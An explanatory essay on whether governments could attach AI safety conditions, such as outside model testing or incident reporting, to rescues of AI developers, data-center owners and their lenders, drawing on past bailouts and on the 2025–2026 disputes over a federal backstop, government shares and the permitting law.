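# Attaching safety conditions to government rescues of AI companies and data-center lenders

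## What a conditional rescue is and how it gives a government influence

A government rescue, or bailout, is help that keeps a distressed firm or market going on terms that private investors would not offer. In a conditional rescue, the recipient accepts obligations in return, such as pledging assets or freezing its executives' pay. Governments have made such deals with an aircraft maker, car companies, banks and a city. They might one day face the same choice over an AI developer, a data-center company or one of their lenders, and the industry's borrowing has made that less remote. In its 2026 report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that opposes any AI rescue, reports that new debt tied to AI infrastructure reached $125 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than seven times the figure for the same months of 2024. In November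 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop, meaning a promise to cover losses or lend if private money fails, and then backed away from the remark.

Critics of an AI rescue now use the legal scholar Cheryl Block's definition of a bailout. In *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, Block (1992) defined it as any government intervention that aims to help an enterprise in financial distress and to prevent its failure. Under a test she borrowed from antitrust law, a firm is in distress when it probably cannot meet its financial obligations in the near future. A rescue differs from an ordinary subsidy because it aims to prevent failure, while a subsidy rewards some activity, such as research or hiring, regardless of the recipient's financial health.

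A rescue can be a bailout whether or not it costs the government money. The US government made a $311.1 million profit on the share-purchase rights it took from Chrysler, but Block still calls the rescue a bailout because the government accepted a risk that commercial lenders had refused.

### The forms of a rescue

Open help for a firm or market mostly takes one of five forms:

- In a direct loan, the government lends its own money. New York City received $2.3 billion in short-term federal loans after it lost access to the bond market in 1975.
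- In a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a private lender if the borrower does not, which lowers the borrower's interest rate. Lockheed, the aircraft maker, borrowed $250 million this way in the 1970s.
- In a purchase of shares, the government becomes an owner. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, took 80 percent of the failing bank Continental Illinois and chose its new managers.
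- In a purchase of assets, the government buys what a firm cannot sell elsewhere at a bearable price. The 2008 rescue law paid for bad mortgage investments that banks wanted off their books.
- In emergency lending to a whole market, a central bank offers credit to every eligible borrower. The Federal Reserve did this when credit seized up in 2007, assuring banks of as much short-term money as they wanted.

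When a borrower defaults, a full loan guarantee costs the government almost exactly as much as a direct loan would, though a guarantee looks cheaper because no public money moves before a default. *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, compared the two, drawing on the rescues of the 1970s. In both cases, the government loses the principal plus any unpaid interest, minus what the collateral sells for. If a hypothetical company defaults on $1 billion, owes another $50 million in interest, and leaves behind data-center equipment that sells for $600 million, the public loses about $450 million either way. GAO noted that guarantees do have the advantage of speed, since politicians find it easier to agree on help that requires no immediate spending.

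The form of a rescue also affects how much a government can ask for. Loans and guarantees come with contracts, which can include covenants, promises that give the lender stated remedies if they are broken. A large block of shares brings votes and sometimes the power to replace managers. A government that buys assets has little hold over the seller afterwards unless it writes further terms into the sale. Lending to a whole market is probably the weakest tool for changing one company's conduct, because the lender sets common terms and wants many borrowers to come forward.

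### Overt and covert rescues

Block calls those five forms overt because anyone can see that the government is helping and whom it is helping. She contrasts them with covert rescues, in which a troubled firm gets a tax break, relief from a costly rule, or protection from competition. Import limits count as covert rescues because they let domestic producers raise prices. The "failing firm" defense in antitrust law also counts, because it lets a company buy a failing rival when the merger would otherwise be illegal.

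The savings and loan crisis shows why she advised against covert rescues. When high interest rates threatened savings and loans, which were small mortgage lenders, around 1980, the federal government first helped them covertly, through tax breaks and looser supervision. The lenders used their new freedom to make riskier loans. According to the Open Markets Institute, taxpayers paid $160 billion for the overt rescue that followed.

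Critics now apply the label to AI. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) cite a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026. It would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law and help data-center construction, but they concede that it contains no explicit instruction to bail anyone out. They also cite a White House call to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents and a decision about data-center debt at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Scherer also wrote the Open Markets report.

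The SEC decision is the easiest of these to check, and it fits Block's definition poorly. A law firm asked the agency's staff whether bonds backed by data centers fall under a rule, written after the 2008 crisis, that makes the seller of such bonds keep part of the risk. The staff agreed that they do not. According to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention* (2026), the argument depended on whether a building is the kind of asset that converts itself into cash, as a mortgage does when the borrower repays it. It did not depend on any company being in financial distress. The staff's letter has no legal force and does not mention chips. It makes the debt easier to sell, so the critics have a point about who benefits, but in July 2026 it was closer to ordinary deregulation than to a rescue. Granting the same relief to a data-center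 company about to default would be closer to a rescue.

Covert help is a poor way to obtain safety conditions because it usually involves no bargain. A regulator who helps a company by interpreting a definition generously, for example, gets no promise in return. A legislature could attach duties to an exemption, but GAO observed that tax and regulatory relief are hard to target at a single recipient, whereas a loan is easy to target. Block, in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, written after the 2008 crisis, expected indirect help to continue even if Congress eliminated open rescues. A ban on open rescues might therefore leave the industry still receiving help, but without safety conditions.

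### Three kinds of condition

A condition is something the recipient must do, or refrain from doing, in return for the help. Past rescues have mixed conditions that serve different purposes, and it helps to separate them because a good argument for one may not support another.

Some terms protect the taxpayer. GAO recommended four protections: sacrifices from creditors, workers and others with a stake in the firm; government approval of the firm's main plans and contracts; collateral, with the government first in line for it; and payment for the risk. A fee large enough to match the risk would drain cash from a company that is already short of it, so GAO suggested modest fees together with a stake in any recovery, for instance through warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Warrants cost the firm no cash up front and become valuable only if the firm recovers.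 Collateral is a weaker protection when it consists of specialized equipment, which may be worth little to anyone except the company that failed.

Other terms limit how the recipient uses its money, by capping executive pay or stopping dividends and share buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares, which pass cash to shareholders). These limits partly protect the loan too, since cash paid to shareholders cannot repay it, but they also respond to public anger at paying for other people's mistakes. How much they achieve depends on how they are written. The 2008 bank rescue barred new contracts promising senior executives large severance packages but, as Open Markets Institute points out, let them collect the packages they already had.

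A condition may instead serve another public aim, such as jobs, fuel economy or safety. GAO's acting head told Congress in *Auto Industry* (Dodaro, 2008) that lawmakers had required Chrysler in 1980 to meet energy-efficiency goals as well as limits on executive pay. A safety condition for an AI company is of this kind, and might require outside testing of new models or prompt reports of serious incidents.

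Conditions that require testing or delay a model's release are the hardest to justify as protection for the loan, because testing costs money and a delayed model earns nothing toward repayment. A careful lender would still want some precautions, since a company whose system causes a disaster may lose its customers and face ruinous claims. But the lender can lose only what it lent, while the harm to everyone else could be far larger. Protecting the loan therefore justifies some security and reporting requirements, but far less caution than a public worried about dangerous AI might want.

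GAO warned Congress against requirements "extraneous to the central purpose of the program", a warning that opponents of safety conditions could quote with some effect. GAO reasoned that conflicting goals raise the cost of a rescue and make it less likely to succeed. For several years, officials were unsure whether the main purpose of Conrail, the company Congress created from bankrupt railroads, was to save jobs or rail service.

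Yet GAO also criticized Congress for the opposite failing. Lawmakers had cited Chrysler's small, fuel-efficient K-car as a reason to help the company, but the law they passed did nothing to ensure that Chrysler would keep developing such cars. GAO said that if Congress wants a particular result, it should write the law to pursue that result as directly as possible. Under this advice, safety is extraneous to a rescue whose stated purpose is to keep credit flowing to data centers, unless Congress also names safer AI as a purpose in the statute and tells administrators how to weigh it against repayment.

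### The argument for safety conditions, step by step

The case for attaching safety conditions to a rescue rests on five premises:

1. A distressed firm needs money that private investors will not supply on terms it can bear.
2. The government can supply that money, and can also withhold it.
3. The firm will therefore accept duties that it would resist if a legislature proposed them as regulation.
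4. The firm will keep those duties.
5. The duties will reduce the danger from its AI systems.

Each of these can fail, and the sections that follow test them.

The power to withhold money is weaker than it sounds, though governments do sometimes refuse a rescue. Congress let the Penn Central railroad go bankrupt in 1970, although President Nixon and the Federal Reserve both favored a rescue. In September 2008 regulators let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, but the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG almost immediately afterward. Congress then passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, whose stated aims included "ending bailouts", according to Casey and Posner's *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (2016). Block said in Martin's *Financial regulatory systems fragmented and unprepared for next crisis, says bailout expert* (2012) that such promises "simply are not credible", even when Congress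 puts them in a statute. In 2023 regulators guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the legal insurance limit.

A firm that expects a rescue even if it refuses the government's conditions has little reason to concede much. It also has a reason to take more risk beforehand, because it expects someone else to bear the loss. This tendency is called moral hazard. For example, a lender that expects a government to cover losses on its data-center loans may lend more, and to weaker borrowers, than it otherwise would.

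In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, asked Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. If Democrats made and kept that promise, there would be no overt rescue to attach conditions to.

The conditions a firm will accept depend on its outside option, the best thing it can do if it turns the rescue down. Let *R* be the value of the rescue, before conditions, to the people who decide for the firm, *B* the value to them of their best alternative, and *c* the cost to them of the conditions. They accept only if *R* − *c* is at least *B*, so the government can impose conditions costing them at most *R* − *B*. If a rescue is worth $10 billion to them and bankruptcy, their best alternative, would leave them $7 billion, the limit is $3 billion. GAO similarly wrote that creditors will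 not make concessions that cost them more than they expect to lose in a bankruptcy.

Fees, warrants, pay caps and safety duties all draw on that same $3 billion. An official who secures better financial terms for taxpayers has less left to bargain with for safety, and cheap duties will be easier to win than expensive ones. Incident reporting might cost a developer very little, while holding back a new model for several months could use up the whole amount.

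A firm that signs the government's conditions may still not comply with them. Under the Chrysler rescue, a breach could have made the whole debt due at once. But calling in the loan may bankrupt the company that the government set out to save, so managers may doubt that the government would do it. A covenant also normally ends when the borrower repays, and GAO liked warrants partly because they encourage fast repayment. Chrysler repaid its guaranteed debt seven years before the final deadline. This was good for taxpayers, but a safety duty that lasted only as long as the loan would have ended seven years early too.

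Compliance also does not guarantee less danger. GAO wanted Congress to set measurable goals, and noted that Chrysler employed about half as many workers after its rescue as before, so it was unclear whether the program had "maintained employment". Safety is harder to measure than employment. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran a test or filed a report, and still not know whether its next model is any less dangerous. Any assessment of whether a conditional rescue reduced danger also has to include the effects of the rescue itself. It may keep in business a company that would otherwise have stopped training new models, or would have sold its models and chips to an owner who might be more careful or less.

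## The 2025 dispute over a federal backstop and what has happened since

By early December 2026, no AI developer, data-center company or lender to the industry had publicly asked the US government for a rescue. The argument over a possible rescue began in November 2025 with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Critics have since called gifts of company shares to the government and a law on environmental permits "bailouts", though neither fits Block's definition well.

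### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal backstop could help finance future data centers. Such a guarantee saves the borrower money even if the government never pays out. For example, if a company borrows $10 billion and a guarantee lowers its interest rate from 9 percent to 5 percent, it saves $400 million a year, and taxpayers take on the risk that the lenders were charging for. Friar soon corrected herself, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

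The next day David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025). He argued that the United States has several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want" government guarantees for its data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States but said OpenAI had not formally applied for any.

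On November 7, unnamed officials said that the administration was not considering a backstop and had no plans to, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Those anonymous statements don't commit the administration to refusing one later. Sacks's reasoning also covers only the case where one developer fails and its rivals stay healthy. It offers little guidance on what to do if lenders stopped financing the whole industry at once. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht doubts that even the first case is realistic, because OpenAI has signed so many deals with suppliers and partners that its failure could bring down much of the industry.

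Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to White House officials the same month demanding assurances that they would not bail out OpenAI or its competitors. Quartz quotes her description of the pattern she feared: "take on enough debt, make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout".

OpenAI's formal requests were narrower than the dispute suggested. On October 27, nine days before Friar spoke, the company asked the White House science office to extend a tax credit for advanced manufacturing to AI servers, AI data centers and electrical equipment such as transformers. It also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American makers of grid equipment. Under Block's definition, the requests were for ordinary subsidies. They would still have made OpenAI's expansion cheaper, and Tom's Hardware noted that big cloud companies and power suppliers could benefit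 too. Leicht complains that after Friar's remark, critics treated the requests as pleas for a bailout, and he seems right about this.

Leicht argues that OpenAI gains from looking too big to fail even if no rescue comes. Investors lend more readily when they think the government will back the borrower, and politicians hesitate to withdraw support from a company whose collapse they fear. He argues that Friar's remark damaged OpenAI because it forced the White House to deny in public what investors had been free to assume. He gives no figures on borrowing costs before and after the denials, so we can only guess how much investors relied on that assumption.

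He also doubts that a rescue was ever likely, because AI developers employ few people compared with carmakers and voters dislike the industry. He adds that a crash would weaken the strategic argument, since opponents could ask why such an important technology had not earned the revenue its makers forecast. But a company can build something useful and still fail because it borrowed too much or too soon, as the bankrupt railroads did, and governments kept the trains running.

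### The 2026 talks about government shares in AI companies

Altman had meanwhile been promoting a different idea, in which AI companies would voluntarily give the government some of their shares and the government would spend the returns on a public purpose, such as a payment to every household. He first raised it with President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which broke the news of the talks in June 2026. OpenAI had published a version of the plan that April, calling it a "Public Wealth Fund".

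Members of the cabinet disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, federally sponsored investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred something like a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. Semafor, which reported both proposals, found that officials had made no decision and that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that households might wait a very long time for any money because AI companies spend their profits instead of paying dividends.

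In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company. In *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, Axios described the conversations as very preliminary and said the aim was for other developers to give up similar stakes. Axios also said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government acquired its 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing, but no equivalent law covers AI developers.

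Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not take part in the talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), published days after the news about OpenAI. In October the company made its own pledge of at least 5 percent of its shares to a public-benefit fund, according to Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026). The company would not say whether members of the public would receive shares directly, according to Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin's *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (2026).

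In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the leading AI companies, to be paid in stock. The industry's supporters of a public fund were discussing much smaller stakes of 1 to 5 percent, according to Axios. The shares in Sanders's fund would carry board seats and votes. His bill was still forthcoming when NOTUS described it, and Congress has not enacted it.

In an interview with TIME on September 28, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI developers, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026) reported the remark on October 1 in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. By early December, neither the government nor any of the leading developers had announced an agreement on a stake.

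None of these proposals was a rescue, since the companies were not in distress and were to give the government something of value. They matter here because a stake could change how the government behaves if one of these companies later runs out of money. Critics quoted by NOTUS and Quartz expect a stake to make the government more lenient on safety rules and quicker to offer a bailout.

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, warned that a government with a stake in AI companies would be less willing to impose or enforce safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth around $1 trillion once they sell shares to the public, so a 5 percent stake in either company would be worth about $50 billion. If regulators delayed a dangerous model and the delay caused the share price to fall by 10 percent, the public fund would lose $5 billion on paper. The conflict was already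 practical in July, when the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

Owning 5 percent of a company gives a government only a weak financial reason to rescue it, because the government recovers just $5 billion of every $100 billion in share value that a rescue restores. Political pressure for a rescue could be much stronger, depending on who held the shares. If they were in millions of children's accounts, as Bessent preferred, parents would see the balances fall and want the government to act. The same loss might draw less notice in a single fund of the kind Lutnick favored, particularly if the fund also owned other assets.

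A gift of shares would also be a poor substitute for safety conditions. A 5 percent stake cannot outvote the other owners, and the reports of the talks describe no requirements for testing or releasing models. The 50 percent stake Sanders proposed would give the government control, but the government would also lose ten times as much as with a 5 percent stake if a rule lowered the share price.

### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

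On October 22, 2026, Bessent played down the possibility of "systemic" risk from the AI boom, meaning risk to the whole economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Bessent heads the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of regulators whose job is to spot such risks.

Two weeks later, on November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data-center construction, according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Chip stocks fell further than the wider market, and their main index lost a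 quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), by 24/7 Wall St. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 level, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

A scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, added to the losses. The sector lost $500 billion in value in the scandal's first six days, according to *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), an article by Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California. Trump then intervened to restore Nvidia's chief executive, and some critics called this the first government bailout of the industry, as Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported.

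A company can lose half its market value and still pay its lenders on time, so a falling share price does not by itself put it in distress in Block's sense. But it does make raising cash by selling new shares more expensive, which hurts most when a company needs outside money to finish projects it has started. Schiff is probably right to worry most about the smaller infrastructure companies, which have borrowed billions against chips, data centers and rent they have not yet received.

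On November 23, Schiff predicted that if the bets fail, the industry's investors "will no doubt turn to Washington for emergency rescue", but he named no company that had already asked. A company might ask privately first, since a public request would frighten its lenders. It might also turn to its business partners, as OpenAI could if Nvidia went ahead with a loan guarantee it has reportedly considered.

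### The permitting law as a covert rescue

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the measure that critics most often call a bailout, is now law. Four senators from both parties introduced it on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump signed it two days later (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

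The law makes it harder to stop a project in court after a federal agency has approved it. Opponents used to have up to six years to challenge the environmental review behind an approval, and a judge who found a flaw could cancel the approval. Opponents now have 150 days and must have raised the issue during the public comment period. If a judge finds a flaw, the project can continue while the agency corrects its review. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes these changes.

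Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the law a covert rescue partly because the industry was receiving other favors around the same time. They count federal contracts among these favors, describing government spending on AI as a slow injection of cash that would cushion companies in a crash. They also argue that the industry wanted lasting protection before a Democratic majority took office in January, and that the favors came faster in November as investors sold AI stocks.

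The market crash could have prompted the White House's call to limit cybersecurity liability, which came on November 12, a week after the worst day. But the senators had introduced the permitting bill five weeks before that day, so the crash cannot have prompted it. Two of the bill's four sponsors caucus with the Democrats, and 46 House Democrats voted for it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). That support is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans were rushing to pass the bill before the new majority took over, although 165 House Democrats voted no. Their leaders objected that the bill "guts" the main federal law on environmental review. Supporters also had reasons unrelated to AI. In a study by the research group Resources for the Future, solar and wind projects that opponents challenged in court took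 53 months to begin operating, compared with 38 months for the others.

Faster permits can still help an indebted builder. If a data-center company borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent, a 15-month delay would cost it about $125 million in interest before it earned any rent. Only projects that need federal approval and would have ended up in court get this saving, and it comes too late for a company that cannot make its next payment. The law is therefore closer to a construction subsidy than a rescue. Its rules also apply to many other kinds of projects, including solar farms and transmission lines, so it involved no bargain with an AI developer.

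### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Any rescue that needs new legislation will then have to pass a Democratic House and Senate, and will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Democrats could therefore insist on conditions, but Trump could veto a bill if he disliked its conditions. He repeated his opposition to AI regulation in the TIME interview.

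Some Democrats want to refuse any rescue outright, as the Revolving Door Project has urged. Schiff wants the new majorities to tell the industry that taxpayers will not save it. His own account of 2008 supports Block's doubts about such promises. Officials assured the public that the mortgage trouble was contained, but when it spread, members of both parties reluctantly approved the bank rescue.

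Hearings are a more certain result of the election. In June, Warren pressed the Senate Banking Committee to question Bessent and Lutnick about the industry's debts, and from January her party will decide which hearings that committee holds. Lawmakers could use them to find out who would lose money if a large AI borrower defaulted. Schiff says the industry's complicated corporate structures now hide this.

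## Finding which company would need rescue and what it controls

Before setting terms, an official has to know which company would ask for help and what it controls. Developers choose how to train and release AI models, but other companies own most of the data centers, and investors with no say over the models hold much of the debt.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer makes most of the decisions that safety conditions are meant to change, such as what to train, how to test it and when to release it. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far relied heavily on selling shares for funding, though both plan to borrow more.

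OpenAI is likely to need money sooner. It expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, about 80 percent above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In early December it was still trying to raise $20 billion, which would cover only half of the 2027 shortfall. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reported that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The company also forecasts that its revenue will triple in 2027, and the shortfall could be much larger if it doesn't.

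Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November. Before that sale, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand in its October prospectus. Its weak point is that it could lose revenue faster than it can cut its computing costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has committed to buy at least $475 billion of computing and owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

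If either company failed, its users could switch to a rival's model, which was Sacks's argument for refusing a bailout. Its suppliers would have more trouble replacing it as a customer. Anthropic has pledged to buy at least $389.9 billion in total from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. A rival that won Anthropic's users would need more computing power and might take over some of those contracts, but not if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

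Buying shares might not give a government control over a developer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. The founders could still outvote a government that bought every ordinary share. The government would have to put its safety terms in a contract or require changes to the voting structure before paying.

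### Hyperscalers and chip makers

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Ehsan (2026) calculated in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies now spend more than their operations bring in. They can still borrow, slow construction or stop share buybacks long before they need a rescue.

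Some of the hyperscalers' risk is not included in their reported debt. The financial commentator Feeley (2026) notes in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that Meta could lose up to $68.4 billion on data-center ventures that it does not count as its own. If a hyperscaler did fail, the damage would spread widely, because other businesses run on its computers. Google and Meta also decide for themselves how to train and release models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have some influence over the outside developers who rent their machines.

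Chip makers decide who gets chips, but have little say over how a developer tests or releases a model. They now also guarantee their customers' projects. Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under its guarantees, including $105 billion connected with OpenAI, but had paid nothing by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that Broadcom, another chip company, guarantees $29 billion of the debt of a company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. Chip makers are most likely to have to pay on such guarantees when their own sales are also falling.

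### Neoclouds and data-center owners

Neoclouds are probably the most likely of these firms to run out of money. CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September, and its quarterly interest bill of $846 million was about four times its operating income, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave rules out new unsecured debt as revenue jumps 168% to $3.66bn* (2026). But its customers have signed contracts worth $132.5 billion in future revenue, and CoreWeave expects them to pay about $9 billion in advance over three months.

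Lenders pay close attention to those customers. Feeley reports that a CoreWeave loan with an investment-grade rating cost 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate in March, while a later loan cost 5.5 points above it because the customers had weaker credit. Broadly the same chips backed both loans. The chips are poor collateral, as the cost of renting a leading Nvidia chip fell by about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025, according to one index.

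If a neocloud failed, its creditors could keep the machines running or sell them to a competitor, so the case for rescuing it is fairly weak. A neocloud controls who rents its machines and how they are secured. It can see when a customer uses thousands of chips for weeks, but it can't tell from this whether the resulting model is safe to release.

Data-center owners often put each project in a special-purpose company, which owns the building and owes the debt so that the parent does not. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. The project has issued $27.3 billion in bonds, and Meta rents the campus under an initial four-year lease. *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (Callahan, 2026), written for a finance industry group, explains that owners use different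 lenders as a project matures. Owners commonly build with a construction loan, then repay it by selling bonds backed by the finished building.

The exemption that Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026) reported in August is the SEC staff letter of July 29 discussed earlier. According to *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026), by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that asked for the letter, sellers no longer have to keep 5 percent of the risk, follow a ban on certain conflicts of interest with investors, or disclose outside reviewers' reports before a sale.

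The 5 percent rule probably mattered little, because sellers usually keep 30 percent or more of the risk, according to the firm. But The Next Web reported that a lawyer at a different firm expects sellers to be able to lower that share over time. The lost disclosures could matter more in a crisis, when officials need to know quickly how bad the loans are. The letter also does not settle how every deal is treated. Alston &amp; Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026) warns that securities backed by one borrower's mortgage on one property need separate analysis. Total sales of the exempted bonds had only recently passed $50 billion, so most of the industry's debt takes other forms.

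### Private credit funds, life insurers and banks

Morgan Stanley, which also sold Hyperion's bonds, forecasts that data-center builders will need $1.5 trillion of outside funding through 2028 and that private credit could supply about $800 billion of it. When a private credit fund's loans go bad, its investors take the losses, and the fund may survive if it doesn't let them withdraw quickly. The damage spreads beyond the fund if those investors include life insurers.

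Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are now privately placed, or sold directly to a few investors (Rosanes, 2026, *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*). In 2025, life insurers held $807 billion in private bonds that are hard to sell quickly (Rosanes, 2026, *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*). Both figures cover borrowers in every industry, so they don't measure exposure to AI. State regulators have begun to examine insurers' data-center loans specifically (Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). Insurers have made that job harder by moving long-term obligations to offshore companies and subsidiaries (Berry, 2026, *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*).

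State guaranty funds already provide a form of rescue by paying policyholders when a life insurer becomes insolvent. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, argues that bad AI loans could therefore lead to a bailout that no legislature votes for. He overstates the coverage when he describes the funds as covering all of a failed insurer's liabilities, because state laws cap what each policyholder can collect. The funds bill surviving insurers for the money, though many states let those insurers recover part of it through lower taxes. Because insolvency triggers the payments automatically, a state has no opportunity to ask for safety conditions.

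Banks have lent directly to the industry. A group including JPMorgan and MUFG arranged $38 billion of construction debt for data centers that the cloud company Oracle leases, and in April the banks were taking months to pass the loans on to other investors. A large bank has the strongest claim to a rescue because its failure can stop payments and frighten depositors at other banks. Open Markets Institute argues that technology companies are unlike banks and that their collapse would spread less. That seems right about AI developers but much less so about the industry's lenders, and the institute's own definition of the AI industry includes private credit firms, which are lenders.

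### Likelihood of rescue and control over safety

The middle column below gives rough estimates of how likely the US government or a state would be to step in if the firm had already run out of money. An industry-wide crisis would raise most of these estimates.

| Kind of firm | Likelihood of rescue | Control over safety |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Low to moderate: rivals can serve its users, but suppliers depend on its orders | High: it trains, tests and releases models |
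| Neocloud | Low: creditors can keep its machines running | Moderate: it controls security and can record large training runs |
| Hyperscaler | High, though it is very unlikely to run out of money | High if it trains leading models, otherwise moderate |
| Chip maker | High for Nvidia, lower for smaller firms | Low: it decides who gets chips |
| Data-center owner | Low alone, moderate if many default together | Low: it controls the building and chooses tenants |
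| Private credit fund | Low alone, moderate through lending to the whole market | Very low: it can set loan terms |
| Life insurer | High for policyholders, low for shareholders | Almost none |
| Large bank | High | Almost none, apart from loan terms |

The main difficulty is that lenders and insurers have the strongest claims to government help but make no decisions about AI models. Frontier developers do, but a government can more easily let one of them fail. A hyperscaler that trains its own models would be worth both rescuing and binding to safety terms, but it is the firm least likely to ask for a rescue.

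### How one default could reach an insurer

Suppose a data-center company owns a building worth $1 billion and has sold $700 million of bonds against it, which is usually the most debt allowed in the kind of bond deal the SEC exempted. The building's only tenant is an AI developer.

If an AI developer runs short of cash, misses its rent and asks the government for a loan, officials can demand outside testing, incident reports or a delay in releasing a model, because the developer controls those decisions. They should first check who else has promised to pay. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy will own. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must try to find another tenant at the same price and then try to sell, and Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall (The Next Web, *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, 2026). A government that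 paid OpenAI's rent would therefore save Nvidia money and could reasonably ask it to contribute. However, Nvidia's guarantee covers each lease only once it begins, and Feeley reports that the first phase should start in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year.

If its tenant stops paying rent, the data-center company defaults on its bonds. The bondholders can take the building but usually can't pursue the parent company. A government that lent to the building's owner could demand better security at the site, records of computing use and a say over the next tenant, but it could demand little about the models the previous tenant had already trained.

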